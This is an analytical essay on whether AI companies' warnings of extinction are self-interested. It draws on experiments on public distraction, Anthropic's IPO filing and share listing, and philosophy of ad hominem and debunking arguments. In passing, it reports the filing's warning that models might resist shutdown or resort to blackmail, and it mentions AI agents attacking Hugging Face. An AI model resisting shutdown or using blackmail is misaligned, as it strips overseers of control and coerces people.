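In 2026, Sarah Shoker argued that the distraction benefits AI companies. She told the Associated Press that they are more comfortable discussing extinction than data centers' effect on the environment, hacking by AI agents, mass surveillance or war, according to the Los Angeles Times. Hacking is a poor example, because Dario Amodei used the attack on Hugging Face as a main argument in his September essay. Anthropic has also fought publicly with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Shoker's claim fits data centers better, since the companies need many of them and have little to gain from a debate about their drawbacks. But many voters in that November's exit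 polls still cared about data centers, so two months of talk about extinction had evidently not made them forget the issue.

An essay in Noema said that regulators, the public and AI researchers might be distracted. Of the three, the public is the easiest to experiment on.

### Experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, to keep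 the writing style the same across groups.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale. The p-value in brackets is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent cutoff, three or four would be expected to look significant by chance.

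| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5)** | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| **AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5)** | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| **Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10)** | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| **Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10)** | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

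The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. If they had also distracted people, the last three rows should show negative numbers, but only one does. That drop, 0.42 points, is larger than any of the increases and narrowly missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment partly to check such results, and the drop did not reappear. The June p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of 0.42 is unlikely, at least among Americans. Half of the May participants were British, and nobody has ruled out that Britons reacted differently.

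Hoes and Gilardi's title is therefore a little stronger than their evidence. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The June participants also thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But participants read for only a few minutes, which is little compared with years of news coverage. The ratings also did not force them to choose between risks. A participant could rate both extinction and misinformation a 9, while a Senate committee has to divide limited hearing time between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which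 is closer to a real choice, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

### Legislators, newspapers and research money

Warnings do reach politicians. The Los Angeles Times reported that after the companies' statements in September 2026, Democratic governors rushed to show they were taking the danger seriously. Their staff could have spent that time on other issues, though they might not have spent it on biased software.

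The laws give little sign of distraction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, and told agencies to deal with discrimination, fraud and harm to workers. In May 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI deepfakes. Six months later, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Congress had still not required any company to test its models for safety. If extinction had crowded out other AI issues in Congress, one would expect a testing requirement and no deepfake law. But hardly anyone defends deepfake pornography, while limits on police surveillance or hiring software have powerful opponents and so would be easier to crowd out.

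The two causes can also help each other. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws would have blocked rules on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk, and its defeat saved both. Nobody seems to have measured how legislators divide their time between them. A researcher could start with the six Senate hearings that Leach analyzed, timing the discussion of each danger and comparing it with AI hearings from before 2023.

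News coverage is hard to interpret as evidence of distraction. Suppose a newspaper once ran ten stories a month about AI, six of them about present harms, and now runs 40, 16 of them about present harms. A critic of AI risk warnings could point out that the share of stories about present harms has fallen from 60 to 40 percent. But the number has almost tripled, which a defender could cite in reply. To settle the matter, someone would have to estimate how many stories about present harms the paper would have run if nobody had talked about extinction.

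Whether research on catastrophic AI risk takes money from other AI research probably depends on the funder. Donors such as Dustin Moskovitz came to AI because they feared a catastrophe. Without that fear, their money would more likely have gone to malaria nets or pandemic prevention than to studies of biased software. Displacement is more plausible at a government agency with a fixed budget for AI research, which has to take money from one subject to give it to another. Researchers' time may also be displaced, since a student who spends a career on alignment cannot spend it on surveillance. The campus groups that Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues describe exist partly to influence that choice.

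### Two kinds of advertising

People who call the warnings advertising usually mean that calling AI dangerous implies that it is powerful. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote of "glorified press releases about existential risks" in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The Stochastic Parrots authors had a related worry, that inflated language lures customers into trusting the output of systems like ChatGPT.

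The PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said that caution would make the largest labs look like the safest bets. This is different from the claim that warnings about danger help sell AI. Both could be true, but evidence that buyers value caution is not evidence that warnings about danger attract them.

In November 2025, CBS News described safety and transparency as the center of Anthropic's brand, and reported that some people in Silicon Valley thought Amodei was exaggerating the risks of AI to help his business. Amodei replied that people could already verify some of what he said, and that the rest would depend on the future.

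Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about extinction came to think AI more capable of causing it, which supports the first step of the argument that warnings of danger advertise AI's power. For the rest of the argument to hold, those people must also come to think AI more useful, and then pay for it. No published experiment seems to have tested what customers or investors buy after reading a warning of extinction. Opinion polls provide little evidence either. In the Pew poll that R Street cites, far more Americans rated AI's risks as high than rated its benefits as high, so if the warnings were meant to make the public like AI, they have worked badly. However, a company could still profit from selling a product that people fear but think they need.

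### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing. A prospectus is in some ways better evidence than a speech, because shareholders can sue if it misleads them, but that threat also leads lawyers to include every danger they can think of. Risks took up 93 of the document's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose many risks.

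In its S-1, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or let it act with a lot of autonomy. It also told investors that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and tried hard to sound like a normal company. Thezvi fears extinction himself and wants the labs to be blunter about it, so he would be quick to notice an understatement. Still, if Anthropic believed that talk of extinction raised its share price, it had little reason to play down the risk in the document it wrote to sell shares.

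Anthropic's founders came closest to the hype claim in their letter to shareholders, when they wrote of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which connects its danger with its power. The company also made the argument about brakes openly. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, it said of building reliable and secure systems that "the market will reward it".

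Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident at any AI company could lead to public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business. This is weak evidence against the regulatory capture charge, because the warning appeared in a list of risks, which would not include the advantages a company might get from a licensing law.

Anthropic's account of its business plan in the prospectus is more useful. As thezvi reads it, the company told investors that it intends to "close the loop" by having its models build their successors, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If the prospectus is accurate, the speed limit that Amodei proposed five weeks later would restrict a central part of the company's plans.

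The company also described how its warnings had hurt it politically. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected its public positions to keep attracting criticism from "influential political figures". The company said this could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or visa decisions. It listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of export controls on its models, and its court fight over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. It told investors that it still expected to keep speaking out and backing political groups.

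### The listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the range of $70 to $78 it had announced eight days earlier. It raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, up 17 percent from the offering price, on a day when American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows.

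Investors were clearly willing to buy shares in a company that had warned them of extinction, but that doesn't show they bought because of the warning. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, which is reason enough to buy. The first-day gain of 17 percent was also ordinary, as American listings since 1980 have gained nearly a fifth on average on their first day. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion discussed in early October.

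To separate the effect of a warning from everything else, economists would use an event study. They would estimate how a share normally moves with the market and then look for an unusual movement on the day of the news:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rm)

Here R is the share's return that day, Rm is the market's return, and economists estimate α and β from the share's earlier trading. If a share with β of 1.5 and α of zero rises 1 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent, its abnormal return is 2.5 percent.

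Apparently no one has published an event study of extinction warnings, and the obvious cases would be hard to use. Anthropic had no listed shares when Amodei published his September essay. Prediction markets offered a rough substitute, and thezvi used them to estimate that the company lost about 4 percent of its value when its third-quarter revenue came out. But Jacob Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's call for mandatory rules, Amodei's essay and Trump's "hoax" posts all came within a week, so a price change then could have had several causes. When Amodei published his second essay, Anthropic had been trading for only six days, too few to estimate how its shares normally move. He also used it to announce a delay to the next model, which could have lowered the price even if investors liked the warning.

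Investors may also react to the risk of extinction differently from other risks. Before the prospectus came out, a columnist in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called ending civilization "a doozy of a risk factor". But thezvi observed that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. The risk of extinction gives an investor who cares only about money no reason to pay less for the shares, since no other investment would pay out either. Warning investors about extinction should therefore hurt a company's share price less than warning them about lawsuits. This weakens the common reply that no sane company would frighten its own shareholders.

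### Costs and gains

Anthropic lost sales by holding back its Mythos models and filtering biology research, but those lost sales are not a cost of its warnings, because a cynical company could issue warnings without taking any precautions.

Warning about AI risk exposes a company to lawsuits and political retaliation. In *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Moran (2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Amodei's essays could help the plaintiffs prove that Anthropic knew of the danger. A company that had always called its products harmless could more easily argue that it could not have foreseen the damage. No court has decided the case, so the cost to Anthropic is not yet known.

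The gains are just as hard to measure. Warnings could shrink the market for AI and still help the company that gives them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fear cuts total sales by 5 percent but raises the most cautious company's share from 30 percent to 33 percent. Its sales would rise from 30 percent to about 31.4 percent of the industry's original total. Anthropic and OpenAI could both gain this way only by taking customers from other firms, and those customers would have to care enough about safety to switch. Recent evidence suggests that customers care more about how well a model works. Thezvi attributes Anthropic's difficult third quarter mainly to unpopular models and a strong competitor, and he expected a recovery because its newest model was better.

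On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The new shareholders cannot force him to, since the founders keep 50.1 percent of the vote, but Anthropic's suppliers may be harder to ignore. The Tech Portal reports that the company owes $69.8 billion over the next 12 months, nearly all of it for computing. That is about $1.3 billion a week, roughly its entire weekly revenue in the third quarter.

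## What a motive proves about a claim

Even if someone proved that Anthropic warned of human extinction only to raise its share price, AI might still cause it. People often profit from saying things that are true, as dentists do when they tell patients that sugar rots teeth. But it would be foolish to ignore the motives of people who know more than their audience and have something to sell. Philosophers have tried to work out when a motive justifies doubt, and how much.

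### Attacks on origins and on speakers

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives an example from public health. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoking harmed bystanders. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry drew attention to this history, which had no bearing on whether smoke harms bystanders. Overwhelming independent evidence showed that it does. It would be the same mistake to argue that AI cannot be dangerous because some of the people who fear it took their ideas from a movement with roots in eugenics. Gebru and Torres avoid the mistake as long as they use the link to eugenics to explain these people's values and not to refute their predictions.

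An ad hominem argument attacks the speaker instead of what the speaker said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* calls it "circumstantial" when the attacker alleges that a position rests on self-interest rather than good evidence. In its example, a factory owner's study finds that the factory's pollution is within the law, and people may reject it as self-serving even though it is sound.

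Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied fallacies, used "circumstantial" for a different attack, the charge that a speaker's conduct contradicts his words. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) describes a parent who tells her child not to smoke. "You smoke yourself," the child replies. The child has reason to doubt that his mother is sincere, but he is wrong if he concludes that her argument is worthless. She could show him pictures of diseased lungs, or explain that she has tried to stop and is addicted.

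AI companies face both attacks. Sacks says that Anthropic would gain from the rules it proposes, and Wilcox calls it hypocritical to build what one fears. Amodei answers the hypocrisy charge by saying that less careful companies would build AI anyway. Like the parent's explanation about addiction, this is a reason for doing what one warns against. It may be an excuse, but we can't learn what AI will do from Amodei's excuses, any more than we can learn what smoke does to lungs from a smoker's.

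Walton recommends asking whether the original argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the attacker concludes that the claim is false or only that the speaker is less credible. Anyone who calls the risk a hoax because companies profit from it has drawn the stronger conclusion, that the claim is false.

*Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* argues that people who allege bias rarely mean that it refutes a claim. In a 2005 talk on climate change, a speaker showed a slide saying that people with much to lose from new policies backed almost all criticisms of climate predictions. He later agreed that he had meant the audience to scrutinize those criticisms carefully, not to treat them as refuted. LeCun deserves the same charitable reading, since he gave separate reasons for thinking AI controllable. His readers may still have treated the alleged motive as a refutation.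 Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognize that it is irrelevant.

### The coal company director

In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) imagine an argument about acid rain. Wilma says that reports exaggerate the problem and that dealing with it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob has made a good argument, especially if Wilma had not mentioned her job. But Bob could also have attacked her if she had called acid rain a serious problem, by accusing her of contributing to it.

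The head of an AI company is in a worse position than Wilma because he can be accused of self-interest whichever answer he gives, while she can be accused of it for only one. If Amodei said that AI was safe, critics would point out that he sells it. When he says that it is dangerous, some critics call him a hypocrite and others say he wants publicity or protection from competitors. Each charge could be accurate, since a company can have an interest in both sales and regulation. But a critic who would have alleged self-interest whatever Amodei said learns nothing about AI from the allegation being accurate.

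Krabbe and Walton suggest that a charge of bias should shift the burden of proof without ending the discussion. Wilma could admit that people would expect a coal director to play down acid rain, and then cite an independent agency's investigation. Amodei could likewise cite the academics in Katja Grace's survey. A critic could question the survey, but would need evidence about the academics rather than about Amodei. Krabbe and Walton also warn against "poisoning the well", which means treating a speaker as so dishonest or fanatical that nothing he says could count. Some versions of the "Doomer Industrial Complex" charge come close to this, because they leave anyone funded by a safety donor no way to show that a fear is reasonable.

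### What we have to take on trust

A speaker's motives matter most when he asks people to take his word for something. Readers don't need to trust I. J. Good to judge his 1965 argument about an intelligence explosion, because they can look for flaws in it themselves. Its quality would be the same if a chip salesman had written it. Motives matter only slightly more for an experiment that other people can repeat. For example, a researcher who doubts that AI models resist being shut down can put a model in that situation and see what happens.

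But outsiders could hardly check Anthropic's November 2025 report of an AI cyberattack, because the attackers had used Claude and Anthropic held the records. LeCun therefore had a much better reason to bring up the company's motives there than he would have had in a dispute about Good's argument.

Sacks's claims also vary in how much trust they require. In October 2025, Albergotti summarized his view as being that AI was improving gradually and that predictions of disaster had been wrong. He connected the dispute with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines can do some very hard things but struggle with some simple ones. If models kept failing at simple tasks, they would keep needing human supervision. Anyone can test a model on simple tasks, so Sacks's investments are irrelevant to that argument, though it has been harder to make since a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face.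 Sacks's claims about what donors secretly want are much harder to check, so his own interests matter more there.

Most people will never test a model or read the research, so they have to decide whom to trust. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that we get most of our beliefs from other people, and that we often reject what they tell us by attributing biases to them. He asks how often this can keep a belief rational when people disagree. As his title suggests, the person rejecting a claim may be biased too. Someone who finds self-interest only among people she already disagreed with has probably not looked hard for it among people she agrees with.

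### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Egeland gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who argued that belief in God comes from wishful thinking and is therefore less rational. Such an argument can be good, rather than a genetic fallacy, if the process that produced the belief would have produced it whether or not it was true.

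*Debunking Debunking* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2023) gives the example of Carlos, who learns that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. Carlos then finds out that Alice gives everyone an A. He has lost his reason to think Bob is a good student, but he has no reason to think Bob is a bad one. Philosophers call what Carlos found out an undercutting defeater. If he had learned instead that Bob was failing his other classes, he would have had a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false.

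Bourget and Mendelovici define debunking in terms of probability. Evidence E stops supporting a claim H when a person learns that E is no more likely if H is true than if H is false:

P(E | H) ≤ P(E | not H)

If a company would issue the same warning whatever it found in its laboratory, the warning is no evidence that the danger is real. A critic who proved this would remove one reason to believe in the danger but would still have to answer the others.

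A belief can also have a bad origin and good support. In another of Bourget and Mendelovici's examples, a random cosmic event makes a child called Gabby believe that ripe Gala apples are red before she has ever seen one. By the time she grows up, she has seen plenty of them, so she has good evidence for her belief even though it still comes from the cosmic event. Jacob Coxon feared AI before he helped to build it. If his work gave him good reasons for the fear, it doesn't matter that he already had it. But his case is less clear than Gabby's, because an AI model's behavior is harder to interpret than an apple's color, and someone who is already afraid may interpret it differently.

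*The Archimedean Urge* makes the related point that learning how much a belief depended on chance does not always undermine it. A woman born in 1990 probably knows that smoking causes cancer because she heard it at school. She might never have heard it if she had been born in 1890, but her belief is still well supported. Similarly, a student who came to worry about AI through a university reading group might never have done so at a university without one, but that does not show that the group was wrong.

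Debunking arguments can also apply to people who dismiss the danger. An investor whose shares would lose value if the public turned against AI has a reason to hope the fears are silly. That hope is closer to what Freud meant by wishful thinking than a fear of extinction is.

### An example with numbers

Most speakers are more informative than Alice and less reliable than a perfect witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford use Bayes' theorem to measure the strength of arguments by degree, treating probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. In this setting, the theorem is:

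P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous. All the numbers here are invented to illustrate the method.

| What she hears | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance of hearing it if it is not | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A warning from someone who profits from warnings** | 90% | 60% | 14% |
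| **A warning from someone with no stake** | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| **A denial from someone who profits from denial** | 60% | 90% | 7% |
| **A warning from someone who profits from denial** | 40% | 10% | 31% |

If 100 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, the speaker who profits from warnings warns of 90 of them and 540 of the harmless ones, so 14 percent of his 630 warnings are correct. The speaker with no stake warns of 60 dangerous technologies and 90 harmless ones, so 40 percent of his 150 warnings are correct. The last row assumes that a person who profits from denial must either deny the danger or warn of it.

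Self-interest makes the first warning much less informative, but the warning still raises her belief a little. It would lower her belief only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger. A critic could argue that companies behave this way. A company that had discovered a real danger might hide it from regulators and courts, while one that knew its product was harmless could safely play on people's fears. If such a company would warn 50 percent of the time when the danger was real and 70 percent when it was not, its warning would lower her belief to about 7 percent. This argument is coherent, but it needs evidence about how AI companies behave. It also does not fit well with the executives who warned of extinction before they had companies.

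Claims from interested speakers on opposite sides can cancel each other out. If she hears the warning in the first row and the denial in the third, and the speakers reached their views independently, she returns to exactly 10 percent. Two independent warnings from people with no stake would take her to 80 percent, but if the second person was only repeating the first, she should stay at 40 percent. The researchers in Grace's survey read many of the same papers, so it would be wrong to treat each of them as an independent source.

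### Which way the money points

Applying the example to a real company requires deciding what the company profits from. If Anthropic mainly wants rules that hold back its competitors, its warnings belong in the first row and deserve little weight. If it mainly needs customers and governments to trust AI, they belong in the last row and deserve much more. A company can have both interests, and nobody has measured which is stronger. Many people disagree about how seriously to take Amodei because they disagree about which interest matters more to Anthropic.

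Meta's interest is easier to identify. Platformer reported in August 2026 that the company had created four political action committees to fight state AI laws and planned to spend $65 million that year, partly to support lawmakers who would permit new data centers. So reassurance from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, belongs in the third row, as does reassurance from Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Investors deserve the same scrutiny, both those who have funded warnings, such as Moskovitz and Tallinn, and those who have funded the opposition, such as Andreessen.

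Hinton and Bengio are closer to the second row. They have reputations to protect, as do academics who have built careers on criticizing AI hype, but both groups have much less money at stake than the companies and their investors. Everyone in this dispute has some interest in it, so it makes more sense to compare the size and direction of those interests than to look for someone who has none.

### Cigarettes and ozone

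In January 1954, American cigarette companies published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. A reader would have been right to distrust it because of who had paid for it, but that was only a reason to ignore the advertisement, not to conclude that smoking causes cancer. The evidence for that came from researchers in Britain and the United States, who had compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other people. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill then followed about 40,000 British doctors and found that the smokers were more likely to die of the disease.

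The history of ozone-depleting chemicals is a harder test, because a company's apparent interest changed. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, disputed the evidence and opposed early regulation. In 1986 it began to support international limits, and in 1988, a year after countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol, it promised to stop making CFCs. By then DuPont was in a better position than most of its rivals to sell the more expensive substitutes, so it could hope to gain from the treaty.

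Someone who judged the science by DuPont's interests would have concluded in the 1970s that CFCs were dangerous, because the company profited from denying it, and by 1988 that they were harmless, because it might now profit from the alarm, though the chemistry had not changed. Scientists settled the question with measurements. In 1985 British scientists reported a large springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 research aircraft found that ozone there was lowest where a chlorine compound produced from CFCs was most abundant.

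Both dangers turned out to be real, which is partly why people remember these cases. But warnings that serve the interests of the people giving them can also be false or greatly exaggerated. In the 1880s American dairy producers told Congress that margarine was unwholesome, and in 1886 they got a federal tax on it. So history doesn't support assuming that companies' warnings are always true or always false. AI companies have acted more like DuPont than like the tobacco companies, since they have acknowledged a danger and asked for rules that would also bind their rivals. This resemblance gives critics a reason to examine those rules, but it isn't evidence that there is no danger.

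### The danger and the rule

A rule can serve a company's interests even when the danger is beyond dispute. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco, with the support of Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker. Competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to take customers from the leading brand. The law may have protected Philip Morris, but that doesn't weaken the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer.

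If investigators found that OpenAI had written a licensing law to shut out its competitors, that would be a good reason to repeal or rewrite the law, but it wouldn't show whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. A government that rejected the law would still have to decide what to do about such models.

Accepting a rule just because the danger is real would be equally wrong. Someone who agrees with everything Amodei says about the danger can still think his company's draft bill was bad, as Nathan Calvin did. People who share a company's fears but not its interests are especially useful judges of its proposals, because they would lose the most from a rule that protected the company without preventing the disaster.

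Legislators can use a company's interests to decide which parts of a bill to read most carefully. If the bill would require tests that the company already runs, legislators should ask whether another test would reduce the danger as much at a lower cost to small firms. If the bill would exempt the company from state laws, they should compare the bill with the laws it would replace. They can do this from the text of the bill and some facts about the industry, without deciding whether the company's executives are sincere. They need to rely on the company's word only for claims they cannot check, such as how long a safety test takes or how much it costs.

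### When only the company can look

AI companies' motives matter more than a simple warning about the ad hominem fallacy would suggest, because outsiders have to rely on the companies' testimony for many of the most important facts. The textbook advice is to set the speaker aside and examine the evidence, but critics can reasonably reply that this is often impossible with AI. The leading companies control their most capable models and the records of how they trained them, and they employ many of the people who understand both. When Anthropic says that AI is speeding up the company's research, for example, the public cannot check the claim directly.

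The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related explanation by Steve Oswald and Thierry Herman of how bad arguments can look good. A speaker who knows more than the audience can present only the facts that favor a conclusion.

This kind of selection can mislead people even about experiments they can check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the company publishes only the alarming test, outsiders can check the methods and find nothing wrong. They could discover the mistake by repeating the test, but only if they had the model. A company that wanted to reassure people could instead publish only the tests its model had passed.

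Critics can also question the independence of outside experts, as many of Wei's interviewees did when they raised academic capture. If companies pay for a professor's computing power and hire her students, her warning may belong between the first two rows of the table.

This is the best case for paying attention to motive, and it justifies a good deal of distrust. But distrusting a company's warning should only move people back toward what they would have believed without it, which was 10 percent in the example, not zero. The same distrust applies to a company's claim that its latest model is safe. Outsiders often can't check that claim either, and the company needs people to believe it before it can sell the model.

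Outsiders are also less dependent on the companies than this reply implies. They can download open-weight models, some of which are now close to the best closed ones, and run their own experiments without anyone's permission. Even people who fear extinction should take this seriously as an argument against broad restrictions on open weights, which would leave the public more reliant on what a few companies choose to report. For the models that companies keep to themselves, embedded evaluators could do some of this checking if the companies let them see every result. An evaluator who had seen all 20 tests would know that 19 had found nothing.
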